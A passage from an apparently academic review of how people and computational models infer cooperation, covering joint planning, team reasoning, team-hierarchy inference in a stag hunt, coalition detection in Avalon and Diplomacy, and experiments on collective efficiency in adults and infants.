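Across this game and another modelled on a four-way road junction, the model's predictions correlated at 0.9 with people's judgments. Its clearest error came at the junction, where one player has to let the other pass. When both players collided in the centre, people rated them as less cooperative than the model did, although partners who mean well can also collide. In one sequence both had waited just before colliding, and Kleiman-Weiner suggests that the model may have given this waiting too much weight. Alternatively, people may have been judging whether the players were acting as a coordinated group.

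*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) combines the same two kinds of planning to describe alliances among three or more agents.

### Two cooperators who each wait for the other

Cooperators may also disagree about whose costs matter more. In one of the grids, one player has to go around the other. The player who takes the detour earns 7 points and the player who waits earns 9. The total is 16 either way, so a group agent with *w* = 0.5 has no preference. With any other weight it does:

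- If player 1 takes the detour, the group's reward is 7*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 2*w*.
- If player 2 takes it, the group's reward is 9*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 + 2*w*.

At *w* = 0.7, player 2's detour is worth 0.8 more. With β = 4, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, the group agent has player 2 take the detour about 96% of the time. But each player simulates their own group agent, and the two agents may use different weights.

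| Player 1's *w* | Player 2's *w* | Exactly one takes the detour | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 92% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 8% | 92% |

In the last row, each player thinks the pair should favour them. Both are planning for the group, but they are nearly always stuck. The middle row shows that an unequal arrangement can work better than an impartial one, as long as both players accept it.

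Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that players settle the matter without talking. After each round, each player works out which weight best explains what both of them just did:

P(*w* | history) ∝ P(history | *w*) × P(*w*)

Suppose a player initially considers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 equally likely values of *w*. If player 1 then takes the detour while player 2 waits, the player's average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.34. If both players plan the next round with that weight, player 1 will take the detour again about 92% of the time, so one accidental concession can start a convention. Because *w* is part of the planning and not tied to any square on the grid, the pair can carry the convention into a new game.

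This is a version of virtual bargaining, the theory that people coordinate by working out what they would agree to if they could negotiate. It has the unattractive implication, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept, that a patient player who insists on the advantage will end up with a larger share. If both players wait, however, the best explanation under the formula is *w* = 0.5, because any unequal weight would have led one of them to go around. A stand-off therefore moves stubborn players back towards equality, where they have an even chance of getting past each other.

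Changing *w* doesn't help a pair choose between clockwise and anticlockwise, because both players do equally well either way. The researchers therefore let past success raise the value of a joint action, so a pair that happened to go clockwise once will tend to do so again. This tendency doesn't carry over to other grids.

### Whether people converge on tacit agreements

Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, looked for tacit agreements in a game of 30 rounds. In each round, two players decide separately whether to press a button. In the simpler of two experiments, the scores were:

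- 7 for the player who presses and 3 for the other, if only one presses
- 1 each if neither presses
- −1 each if both press

Both players see the roll of a coloured die before choosing whether to press. A "red" player and a "blue" player can coordinate by each pressing only when their own colour comes up. They could equally well press only on the other's colour, or take turns and ignore the die. In the other experiment, where the scores varied and some rolls matched neither player, the share of pairs in which exactly one player pressed rose from 47.5% in the first round to 67.8% in the last.

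The researchers' model counts how often the partner has pressed on each colour and on odd and even rounds, and becomes less likely to press on the colours and rounds where the partner tends to press. It predicted 73.6% of choices in the simpler experiment and 67.0% in the other, compared with 59.7% and 61.5% for a reinforcement learning model that tracked only whether pressing had been rewarded.

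So people notice these patterns and use them, but the comparison is weaker evidence that they reason about agreements. A self-interested player who had noticed that their partner always presses on red would also stop pressing on red, as a best response. The reinforcement learning model had no access to colours or turns, so the comparison couldn't test this alternative. Le Pargneux and colleagues plan to compare their model with level-k reasoning in later work.

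### How well the two modes predict real pairs

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their model on four grids, of which two were coordination games and two were social dilemmas. About 50 pairs of online participants played each grid for 30 rounds with the same partner. They earned a bonus for their points and didn't know how many rounds there would be.

Before each round, the model used the pair's earlier rounds to infer whether each player was cooperating or competing, and which conventions they had formed. It then predicted whether both would reach a goal. The researchers compared it with two versions that each had only one mode of planning. The table shows how closely each version's predicted rate of joint success matched the actual rate across pairs.

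| Grid | Both modes | Compete only | Cooperate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game A (choose a direction) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Coordination game B | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Social dilemma C (one player goes around) | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Social dilemma D | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The differences between columns are more informative than the 0.97s, because the full model uses a pair's earlier play. Any method that expected pairs to carry on as before would probably do fairly well. In the coordination games, both kinds of planner often choose the same actions, so one mode is enough to predict play reasonably well. In the dilemmas, some pairs settled into cooperating and many did not, and neither single-mode version could predict which pairs would cooperate.

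The test also treats joint success as the sign of cooperation. That is reasonable in the dilemmas, but in the coordination games joint success could be due to luck. Most of the evidence that people switch between two modes therefore comes from grids C and D.

### Asking what "we" should do

Team reasoning is an older counterpart to joint planning in philosophy and economics. According to Gold's *Team Reasoning*, Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed it separately to deal with games in which many people make a sensible choice that standard game theory can't explain.

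The simplest of these games is Hi-Lo. In *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, Blomberg (2021) describes a version with two footballers who can't communicate. One has to pass left or right, and the other has to run left or right to receive the ball. Matching on the left is worth 10 to each, matching on the right is worth 5, and failing to match is worth nothing. They should obviously both choose left, but a player who chooses a best response can conclude only that they should go left if their teammate goes left and right if their teammate goes right. The teammate is in the same position, and expecting each other to go right would be just as self-fulfilling as expecting each other to go left.

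People have no trouble with this. *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) cites an experiment in which 54 of 56 students chose the better option, even when the payoffs were in a ratio of only 10 to 9.

A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out the reasoning as an argument with explicit premises:

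1. I am a member of this group.
2. We all identify with the group, and we all know this about each other.
3. We all want the group's payoff to be as high as possible, and we all know this too.
4. We all know that one particular combination of actions achieves that.
5. So I should do my part of that combination.

These are close to the steps of joint planning. The argument requires a single best combination, and Gold and Sugden leave open what a team should do when there are several. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' weights and conventions are one way to choose among them.

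Theories of team reasoning differ on when a person should reason this way. In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), Sugden makes it depend on assurance that the others have accepted the same principle. For Bacharach, it depends on framing, meaning whether a person happens to see the problem as one "for us". Someone who sees it that way may still doubt that the other person does.

Gold and Sugden show how such a doubt can change the right choice. Suppose the group's payoff is 8 if both players cooperate, 6 if neither does and 5 if only one does. Each player has a probability ω of thinking as a team member, and those who don't will compete. If every team reasoner cooperates, the group's expected payoff is 8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)², which is greater than 6 only when ω is above one half. Below that, even a team reasoner should compete. So an observer who sees someone compete can't conclude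 that the person didn't care about the team without also knowing how much they trusted their partner.

### Whether joint planning assumes what it should explain

A sceptic could say that this account is circular, because it explains why people maximise the pair's score by describing a way of planning that maximises the pair's score. The economist Ken Binmore made a related complaint about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, calling the argument for it "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argued that if the payoffs include everything a player cares about, a rational player must choose the dominant option. In his view, people who cooperate must care about something the payoff table leaves out, such as fairness, and the economist should correct the table and keep the ordinary theory.

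Defenders of team reasoning reply that individual best response can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Competing pays more whatever a player predicts the other will do, so a level-k reasoner above level 0 always competes, apart from occasional errors. Yet Gold and Sugden report that 40 to 50% of participants typically cooperate in experiments with the game, even when they play for money, anonymously and only once.

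Correcting the table doesn't fully solve the problem either. Gold and Sugden take a dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, and suppose that each player now cares only about the average of the two scores:

| | Other cooperates | Other competes |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 8 | 5 |
| I compete | 5 | 6 |

This is a version of Hi-Lo. Two perfect altruists who each choose a best response could still end up competing if each expects the other to compete. To avoid this, they need to plan together as well as care about each other's outcomes. This is why helping, as Ullman and colleagues define it, isn't the same as working together.

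The individualist can reply that a player who expects the other to choose at random would average 6.5 by cooperating and 5.5 by competing, and so would cooperate. Gold and Sugden accept that most theories of imperfect rationality make this kind of prediction, but they find it unsatisfactory to explain such an obvious choice by a failure of rationality.

The grid experiments don't settle the dispute, because their participants played the same partner for 30 rounds. Kleiman-Weiner notes that self-interested players can rationally sustain cooperation in a dilemma that repeats indefinitely, since each can punish the other for competing. The compete-only version leaves out this motive because it plans within a single round. Its failure in the dilemmas is therefore evidence against short-sighted competition, but participants may still have cooperated out of long-term self-interest. The one-shot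 experiments are better evidence for team reasoning, although they can't rule out the other motives that Binmore would expect participants to have.

### Shared intentions and unwilling partners

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains joint action without appealing to a group agent. In his account, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, partly because of the other's intention, and each intends that their more detailed plans fit together. Both must also know all this. Bratman calls the intentions interlocking and the plans meshing. Their plans don't mesh if one person plans to paint the walls red and the other blue.

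Joint planning produces something similar, since each player's part comes from a plan that includes the other's. Kleiman-Weiner draws the connection but leaves a full comparison for later. Plans can also mesh to different degrees. Two cooks who make a main course and a dessert need to agree only on who makes which, while two who make a single dish have to keep adjusting to each other. An observer of the second pair sees many more moves from which to infer a shared plan.

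Blomberg points out that Bratman's account is demanding, because each person must have intentions about the other's intentions. Young children seem to cooperate without them. Gold and Sugden object that the basic account is also too broad. Suppose two people regularly want the same resource, and by custom one takes it all while the other backs down to avoid a fight. Each acts on correct beliefs about what the other intends, and their plans fit together, but they aren't doing anything jointly. Bratman adds that partners must be ready to help each other if problems arise and must respond to each other as they go. Gold and Sugden think these requirements rely on an understanding of cooperation that the account was supposed to provide. They instead distinguish joint action by the reasoning that led to the intentions.

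Imagining a group agent doesn't ensure cooperation, because, Blomberg argues, one part of an agent can force another to do its share. In one of Blomberg's examples, two people commit to hiking up a mountain as one, and one of them carries the other up, struggling. They may still be acting like a single agent climbing the mountain, but they aren't cooperating. Blomberg suggests that partners instead think of themselves as parts of a properly functioning body.

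The grids mostly avoid this problem because players can't push each other. But the group agent's reward wouldn't rule out pushing if the game allowed it, as Ullman and colleagues' maze did. And at *w* = 1, the reward gives player 2 no weight, so the "cooperative" plan is for player 2 to accept any loss that benefits player 1. A devoted assistant and a frightened one could both follow that plan, and an observer who inferred only the mode and the weight would describe them the same way.

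## Working out who is on whose team

With two agents, an observer only has to decide whether each is cooperating or competing. With three, two agents can cooperate against the other, as when two children chase a third in a game of tag. Three agents can be grouped in five ways: all together, all separate, or any one against the other two.

Shum and colleagues represent team groupings with Composable Team Hierarchies, which nest joint planning and best response inside each other. An observer can then ask which hierarchy best explains what each agent did.

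### Building plans out of other plans

The method uses three operations on a stochastic game:

- **Best response** takes a game with one player and returns that player's best policy, which is a rule for what to do in every state.
- **Joint planning** takes a game with several players and returns a policy for each, with all their rewards counted equally.
- **Replace** takes a game and a predicted policy for some of its players, and returns a smaller game without them. The missing players follow their predicted policies automatically, as a level-k player assumes its opponent will.

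These operations can be chained. Best response and joint planning produce the policies that the replace operation takes as input, and the replace operation produces the smaller games that best response and joint planning take as input. The chain starts from a base policy, which is how a level-0 player behaves.

Level-k reasoning is a chain of best responses, and a fully cooperative group is a single use of joint planning on the whole game. The operations can also be mixed. Suppose A expects B and C to team up against it. A can work out what to do in five steps:

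1. Give A its base policy, because A assumes that B and C expect it to be naive.
2. Replace A with that policy, which leaves a game for B and C.
3. Use joint planning to find B's and C's policies as a team.
4. Return to the original game and replace B and C with those policies, which leaves a game for A alone.
5. Find A's best response in that game.

Written as one line, with BR for best response and JP for joint planning:

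A's policy = BR(REPLACE(game, JP(REPLACE(game, A's base policy))))

Here B and C cooperate to compete against A, who anticipates their moves. In another of Shum and colleagues' hierarchies, C is about to betray the group of three, and A prepares for it.

Shum's earlier paper, *Cooperate to Compete*, applied joint planning to tag on a small grid, with two players against one. Twenty people looked at seven positions and chose the next move for every player. In one position, they split about evenly over whether one of the pair should stay put, move right or move down. Moving right made sense if the opponent was moving at random, and moving down if the opponent was planning too. So two people with the same teammate and the same goal may choose different moves because they disagree about how far ahead the opponent is thinking. Some participants also said they couldn't trust a teammate to reason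 at their own level.

### From moves to teams

The observer applies Bayes' rule to the hierarchies, one agent at a time:

P(hierarchy | moves) ∝ P(hierarchy) × Π P(move | state, hierarchy)

The softmax rule converts the agent's action values under a hierarchy into a probability for each move. To find how likely B and C are to be teammates, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the hierarchies in which they plan jointly.

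A hierarchy can always have another layer, so there are infinitely many possible hierarchies. The observer can set a maximum depth or give deeper hierarchies a lower prior. Shum and colleagues considered only hierarchies of depth one in their experiments and gave them equal priors. The experiments therefore don't test whether people recognise more elaborate relationships, such as A's response to an alliance between B and C.

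### Three hunters, two stags and two hares

Shum and colleagues tested the method on a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a small prize alone or a large one together. Their version takes place on a grid with three hunters, two stags and two hares. The rules are:

- A hunter who enters a hare's square catches it and earns 1 point.
- At least two hunters must enter a stag's square at the same time to catch it, and they split 20 points.
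- Hares stay still, but stags move away from nearby hunters, so the hunters have to corner them.
- The game ends as soon as anyone catches anything.

The researchers designed nine scenes, each three moves long, with different layouts and starting positions. Thirty-seven people in the United States watched the scenes and, at three points in each, rated from 0 to 100 how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating, which produced 81 average ratings. In a second experiment with the same scenes, people predicted each hunter's next move, which produced 216 data points. The table compares people's answers in both experiments with those of three versions of the model. The error is the root mean square difference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

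| Task | Model | Correlation with people | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on a team | All hierarchies, weighted by probability | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Who is on a team | Most probable hierarchy only | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Next move | All hierarchies, weighted by probability | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Next move | Most probable hierarchy only | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Next move | Level-k, without joint planning | 0.38 | 0.41 |

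Shum and colleagues point out that weighting all the hierarchies helps more with the team ratings because people were often unsure and could show this on the slider, while in the second experiment each person had to pick a single move.

The poor result for level-k reasoning suggests that people expected some hunters to plan together, but it is weaker evidence of this than a similar result in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be. In a stag hunt, even a selfish hunter should go for the stag if another hunter is reliably doing so, because half a stag is worth 10 and a hare is worth 1. A level-k hunter may ignore the stag only because its chain of predictions starts from hunters who ignore each other. A selfish model that started from a different prediction might do better.

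A selfish hunter can even look like a third teammate. Suppose B and C are about to catch a stag and A can arrive at the same moment. If A joins them, it earns a third of the 20 points, about 6.7, far more than it would get for a hare. If B and C didn't need A's help, they each lose about 3.3 points. Someone watching all three close in on the stag could easily conclude that they were on the same team.

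### How one late turn changes the verdict

In scene (b), B and C seem to be cornering a stag together. At the last minute, C goes for a hare instead, and the impression that they are a team quickly disappears. Similarly, in scene (h), A seems to follow B towards a stag, then turns back for a hare. That one reversal flipped both people's judgments and the model's.

A simplified calculation shows why one move can outweigh several earlier ones. Suppose the observer thinks C is equally likely to be hunting with B or alone, and β is 1, as in the team experiment. At first the stag and a hare lie in roughly the same direction. A step that way is worth 1 more than the alternative to a teammate, who therefore takes it 73% of the time. Both options are worth the same to a lone hunter, who takes the step 50% of the time. One such step raises the probability that C is hunting with B to 59%, and two raise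 it to 68%.

Now C is next to both the stag and the hare, and B is ready to enter the stag's square. The stag is worth 20 to the pair and the hare is worth 1. A teammate would choose the hare only about once in 180 million times, while a lone hunter who expected no help would choose it 73% of the time. When C chooses the hare, the probability that the two are a team drops almost to zero. Catching the hare also ends the game, so B loses its share of the stag.

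People's ratings were less extreme than the model's. They usually changed their minds more slowly and stayed further from complete certainty.

The late turns are also a problem for the simple rule that two hunters are a team if they are getting closer together. Just before C turns away, C and B may be closer than at any earlier point. Shum and colleagues hoped that varying the layouts would make such rules less useful, but they didn't test one against their model. A model based on visual cues did well on some judgments in Ullman and colleagues' maze, so the correlation of 0.90 would be stronger evidence if Shum and colleagues had made a similar comparison.

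### Whether people lean towards seeing cooperation

In scene (c), people concluded that B and C were a team sooner than the model did. Shum and colleagues suggest that people may start with a stronger expectation of cooperation. When the researchers raised the model's prior on cooperative hierarchies, its judgments of this scene became more like people's.

A stronger prior matters most when there is little evidence. If all five ways of dividing three hunters into teams are equally likely, B and C are on the same team in two of them, so the observer starts with a 40% belief that they are teammates. The table compares this observer with one who starts at 60%.

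| How much better a team explains the moves | Starting belief 40% | Starting belief 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally well | 40% | 60% |
| 2 times better | 57% | 75% |
| 20 times better | 93% | 97% |

The two observers end up nearly agreeing, but the second becomes fairly confident much earlier.

Expecting cooperation in this game may be reasonable, because a hunter's share of a stag is worth at least six times as much as a hare. The evidence that people generally lean towards inferring cooperation is also thin. It comes mainly from one scene, and Shum and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing the results. After collisions in Kleiman-Weiner's road junction game, people inferred less cooperation than the model did. People may give players the benefit of the doubt only as long as their movements fit together.

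### When there are too many possible teams

Five groupings are easy to check, but the number rises quickly with the number of agents. Mathematicians call it the Bell number:

| Agents | Possible groupings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 52 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 20 | about 52 trillion |

The number of hierarchies is even larger, because the members of each grouping can also reason at different depths. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations scale poorly. They suggest that people use visible signs of group membership, such as clothing or language, to narrow down the possibilities, at the risk of bias.

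Davis, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2026) build groups up gradually instead of checking every possible grouping. Their model starts with a very simple structure, then places agents one at a time in an existing group or a new one. Larger groups are more likely to gain members. In a standard version of this procedure, if there is already a group of three and a group of one, a fifth agent joins the larger group with probability 3/5, the smaller with probability 1/5, and starts a new group with probability 1/5. The model keeps groupings that explain the agents' interactions well, then infers how the groups are related.

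This also lets the model represent relationships within a team, such as who gives orders to whom. Davis and colleagues showed people short animations of office workers giving orders, inviting each other out or asking for advice. After eight interactions among five workers, people rated four possible structures, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.88 or 0.89 for all three kinds of interaction. The researchers had picked the four structures that the model rated most likely, so the test shows that people and the model rank plausible structures similarly, but not that people would have come up with those structures themselves.

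In a second experiment, people predicted what would happen if one worker was away. In one animation, Pink and Blue gave orders to Yellow, who gave orders to Green and Grey. With Yellow out of the office, people expected Pink to give the next order to Green or Grey. Counting past interactions leads less directly to this answer, because Pink's earlier orders had gone to Yellow. For orders, the model's predictions correlated with people's at 0.83, compared with 0.53 for a model that only counted interactions, but the difference was not statistically significant. For invitations and requests for advice, the counting model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's.

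An observer who can choose the situation needs far less evidence. Xu, Feng and Fang (2024), in *Deviate or Not*, consider a regulator looking for hidden coalitions, for example among bidders in an auction, and assume that coalition members pool their rewards. The regulator offers to take 1 point from an agent and give 2 to another. The first agent should accept if the two are in the same coalition, because the coalition gains 1 point overall, and refuse otherwise.

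The regulator can offer an agent many such trades at once, each benefiting a different agent on a list. If the agent accepts any of them, at least one partner is on the list, so the regulator halves the list and tries again. Doing this for every agent at the same time reveals all the coalitions in about log₂(*n*) + 2 rounds for *n* agents, or about 12 for 1,000 agents. But this speed depends on the agents never making mistakes, because if one accidentally refuses a trade that would have helped a partner, the regulator may continue with the wrong half.

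### Agents who hide or change sides

The hunters in the stag hunt have no reason to hide which team they are on, but the board game Avalon depends on concealment. Three of the five players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies know each other, but most of the Resistance don't know which team anyone else is on. Players vote on who should go on each mission, and any spy who goes can secretly sabotage it.

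Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built a program called DeepRole to play this game. Two players also have special roles, one on each side, so there are 60 possible ways to assign the roles. DeepRole keeps a probability for each:

P(roles | events) ∝ P(roles) × [1 if the roles could have produced the events, otherwise 0] × Π P(player's actions | roles)

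The middle term rules out impossible assignments. If two players go on a mission and it fails, at least one of them must be a spy, which leaves seven of the ten possible pairs of spies. By elimination alone, the probability of being a spy rises from 40% to 57% for each of those two players and falls to 29% for each of the others. DeepRole needs the extra term because it calculates the probability of each player's actions separately. Without the term, it could treat both players as loyal even though their mission failed.

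The final term is harder to get right, because a clever spy may let a mission succeed to seem trustworthy. DeepRole therefore computes strategies in which players consider what their actions reveal. It learned only by playing against itself, yet it outperformed human players online, both as a teammate and as an opponent. This is indirect evidence that its inferences were good, since better planning may also have helped it win. It also did not use conversation, which people rely on heavily in Avalon.

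In the board game Diplomacy, alliances can change every turn. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, negotiating in private before they all give their units orders at the same time. A player can make deals with several others, and may promise the same unit to two of them. Dividing the players into separate teams would not capture these overlapping deals, so *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents a coalition as a network of agreements that players keep.

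One method detects agreements between Diplomacy players by checking whether a conversation changes a language model's prediction of a unit's move. For example, the predicted probability that Italy's fleet will sail to the Eastern Mediterranean may rise sharply after Italy discusses the move with Austria. Detecting agreements is difficult even with the full conversation. In a hand-labelled test, the method found 48% of the agreements, and 63% of the agreements it reported were real.

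Kulkarni and colleagues then estimate whether the players will keep an agreement. For each player, they multiply the value of the agreement by that player's belief that the other will honour it, and use the result to rank the agreement against alternative orders for the same units. The table shows the average score for 7,434 agreements that the method detected, where 1 would mean that an agreement always ranked first.

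| Ranking method | Agreements that players kept | Agreements that players broke |
|---|---|---|
| Value and belief about the other player | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Estimated equilibrium value only | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The combined score distinguishes kept promises from broken ones, partly because its estimate of each player's intentions uses what the players told each other. The equilibrium value doesn't, because it is calculated from the game itself. Some of the supposed agreements were probably detected by mistake, so the exact figures are uncertain.

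### Partners, friends and colleagues

Two colleagues can cooperate closely without being friends. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, extend inverse planning to infer how formal or intimate a relationship is. They treat the pair as a single planner, and add discomfort to the physical effort of an action:

Discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

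Risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, for instance by sharing saliva or revealing a secret. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. Sharing a burrito bite by bite is awkward for new colleagues but easy for a couple, so an observer who sees two people do it has reason to think they are close.

How strongly a choice suggests intimacy depends on what else could explain it. In six experiments, 1,554 people read short stories about pairs who shared things or avoided sharing them. They took biting the same burrito as weaker evidence of intimacy if the pair badly wanted the food or would have had trouble getting a knife. In the food experiments where people judged the relationship, the model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.987. A simpler model that treated risky sharing as a direct sign of intimacy correctly predicted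 the direction of the judgments but did not capture the effects of hunger and effort.

Chen and colleagues treat the pair as one planner, which assumes that both people see the relationship the same way. Their model can't represent someone who reluctantly takes a bite because the other person offered it.

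## What people and infants expect of partners

A model that treats a team as one planner assumes that teammates reach their shared goal with the least total effort, even when that means more work for one of them. Psychologists call this collective efficiency, or coefficiency. An observer who expects it will misjudge partners who don't act this way, so it matters how closely people's behavior matches this expectation. It also matters whether observers do expect coefficiency, and how early in life they start.

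### When two short paths make a long one

Two people can each act efficiently but be inefficient as a pair. In an invented example, Ana has to pass a box through one of two gaps in a wall to Ben, who has to carry it to a shelf.

| Gap | Ana's steps | Ben's steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Ana | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Far from Ana | 5 | 2 | 7 |

If Ana hands over the box at the near gap, she takes her shortest route and Ben takes the shortest route from there to the shelf, but together they walk three more steps than they need to. To save those steps, Ana has to walk further than her own part requires.

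An observer who counts each person's costs separately would see Ana's longer walk as a mistake, or suspect that she wanted something near the far gap. If β is 1, someone who minimises the pair's steps uses the far gap 95% of the time, compared with 5% for someone who minimises only their own. An observer who thought the two equally likely should therefore become 95% sure that Ana is planning for the pair after seeing her use the far gap.

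### Passing a ball across a table

Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019), in *Rationality in Joint Action*, set a similar problem on a touchscreen laid flat on a table. Participants dragged a picture of a football from one corner to the opposite corner, through either of two gaps in a wall. Barriers of different lengths on each side of the wall changed which route was shorter. Twenty-four people did the task alone. Another 24 did it in pairs, standing on opposite sides of the screen. One partner dragged the ball to a gap of their choice, and the other dragged it the rest of the way. The instructions were to avoid hitting the walls and not to communicate, with no mention of short paths.

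| Shorter total path | Choice | People alone | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the nearer gap | Nearer gap | 88% | 85% |
| Through the farther gap | Farther gap | 80% | 97% |
| Both the same | Farther gap | 33% | 79% |

Participants in pairs usually chose whichever gap made the total path shorter, whether that left the longer stretch to them or to their partner. All 24 did so more often than chance in both situations (a rank-biserial correlation of 1.00, the maximum). A selfish first mover would always have used the nearer gap, and one who cared only about sparing their partner would always have used the farther one.

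Participants did care who did the work, though, and when the total paths were equally long, they usually took the longer part themselves. This is evidence that they weren't simply planning the whole route as if they were alone, because people who were alone preferred to start with the nearer gap. Török and colleagues found the same preference for short total paths when one partner made all the choices, so participants weren't just hoping the other person would return the favour.

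### How people weigh a partner's effort

A first mover in this task could still find the best route by imagining one continuous path, without adding up two people's effort. Török, Stanciu and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Joint Action Costs*, used a task that prevented this. Each partner had a circle and a square on their own side of the screen. One partner chose a shape and dragged it back to their starting place, and the other then had to fetch the matching shape. The researchers tested 60 pairs, and each person made the choice in 100 layouts.

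Participants chose the shapes with the shorter combined path 77% of the time. Someone who considered only their own path would have made the same choice in 66% of layouts, so the fair baseline is 66% rather than 50%. All 120 participants scored above 66%.

To measure how much choosers counted their partner's effort, the researchers fitted a formula to the choices. Leaving out a constant for any general preference between the shapes, it is:

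log-odds of choosing the square = −0.367 × extra distance for the chooser − 0.291 × extra distance for the partner

The extra distance is how many centimetres farther the square is than the circle, and is negative if the square is nearer. With only two options, this is the softmax rule, and the two coefficients combine β with the weights that a group agent would give the two players. Dividing each coefficient by their sum gives a weight of 0.56 for the chooser and 0.44 for the partner. The chooser's weight could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.71, which is compatible with equal weights.

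For example, suppose the square is 3 cm farther away for the chooser but 5 cm nearer for the partner. According to the formula, the chooser picks it 59% of the time. If it is 10 cm nearer for the partner, the figure rises to 86%.

Choosers picked the option that shared the work more equally only 47.5% of the time. When equality and efficiency favoured different shapes, they made the efficient choice in 76.6% of trials. They may have been more selfish at the start. In their first five choices, their own effort had an estimated weight of 0.73, though an estimate from so few choices is rough. An observer who sees only the beginning of a collaboration could therefore underestimate how much the partners take each other into account.

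### Saving effort or saving time

Partners in these tasks took turns, so the shortest combined path was usually also the quickest, and a selfish person who wanted to finish early would have chosen it too. Azaad and Sebanz (2025), in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, separated time from effort by letting partners act simultaneously. The chooser picked either a shared goal, where both partners dragged an object, or a solo goal, where only one did. Over the same distance, the shared goal took roughly as long as the solo goal but required twice as much dragging in total.

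Twenty people chose the shared goal more often when it was closer, even if it required more dragging overall. In a second experiment, it made no clear difference whether the chooser or the partner would do the solo work, so choosers weren't just avoiding work for themselves. The researchers then let participants move the objects instantly with a tap, so that farther goals took no more time or effort. People still favoured closer goals, though less strongly. When they tapped a separate button instead of the objects, the preference was too weak to be statistically significant.

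Azaad and Sebanz conclude that people try to save time, partly by using distance as a rule of thumb. *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?* raises the possibility that partners usually think of their two contributions separately and combine them into one plan only when it helps.

Saving time can't explain why people in the ball-passing task took the longer part when both total paths were equal. But the difference between saving time and saving total work matters to an observer whenever partners work at the same time. Suppose one plan takes each partner four minutes, while another takes one partner a minute and the other six. The uneven plan involves less total work, but the even plan finishes two minutes sooner. To judge which plan is more efficient, the observer has to know whether the partners care more about total work or finishing time.

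Choosers also liked acting together for its own sake. In the first experiment, they chose the shared goal at least 59% of the time in every layout, including when the two goals were equally far away and sharing doubled the work. An observer who counted only time and effort would have trouble explaining these choices.

### Less convenient tasks

Most of these experiments made it easy to be an efficient partner. Both people could see every option and compare the effort each required by looking at distances on one screen, and neither had anything to gain by letting the other down. Only one of them chose the plan, so their plans couldn't conflict.

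In *Coordination coefficiency in social interaction*, Weigelt, Török and colleagues adapted the on-screen ball-passing task to a physical space. In a pilot study, 30 people carried a real ball across a ten-metre square, either alone or with a partner waiting to take it at one of two openings. The table shows how often they took the shorter total path.

| Shorter total path | People alone | Pairs |
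|---|---|---|
| Through the nearer opening | 90.8% | 82.9% |
| Through the farther opening | 93.1% | 73.8% |

Pairs were still efficient most of the time, but they were least reliable when efficiency required the first mover to do more, the situation in which pairs had been most reliable on the touchscreen. Perhaps people are more willing to drag a finger a little further for a partner than to walk a few extra metres. Costs may also be harder to combine when partners do different kinds of work. In the doctoral thesis *Co-efficiency*, Török (2021) reports that people then still consider their partner's costs but give more weight to their own.

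Coordination is even harder when both partners have to choose without communicating. The efficient option might then serve as a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the other to choose it. To test this, Török told 50 people online that they would earn points for picking the same shape as a remote partner who saw the same layout. They got no feedback, and the partner didn't exist. Another 50 people did a version in which they selected a shape with one click instead of three.

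The participants chose the efficient shape 63% of the time in the first version and 58% in the second. They would have reached 75% by always choosing the shape nearest their own starting place. Török also compared each participant's choices with everyone else's. The choices matched 56% and 53% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing. In Hi-Lo, by contrast, nearly everyone picks the better option.

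This was not an ideal test, because only 14 people in the first version and 18 in the second said afterwards that they had believed their partner was human. Those who chose efficiently more often matched the others more often. But a general tendency towards efficiency is not enough to coordinate a pair, because two people who each independently choose the efficient shape 63% of the time will match only about 53% of the time.

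### What infants expect

*Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* (Mascaro and Csibra, 2022) tested whether 14-month-olds expect partners to be efficient as a pair. Thirty-two infants first watched six short animations in which a yellow cone collected a ball and pushed it through a gap in a wall, then a red cylinder took the ball and put it on a stack. Sometimes the cone had to go around a barrier, and sometimes the cylinder did.

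Each infant then saw two test films in which the shapes moved identically but the barriers differed. For half of the infants, the barriers made one shape's detour necessary in one film and unnecessary in the other. For the other half, each shape took the shortest route for its own part in both films, but in one film the pair could have shortened their total path by using the other gap. The researchers measured how long the infants kept looking after the action ended.

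| What was inefficient | Looking time, efficient film | Looking time, inefficient film | p | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shape's own path (16 infants) | 9.8 seconds | 15.4 seconds | .041 | 0.56 |
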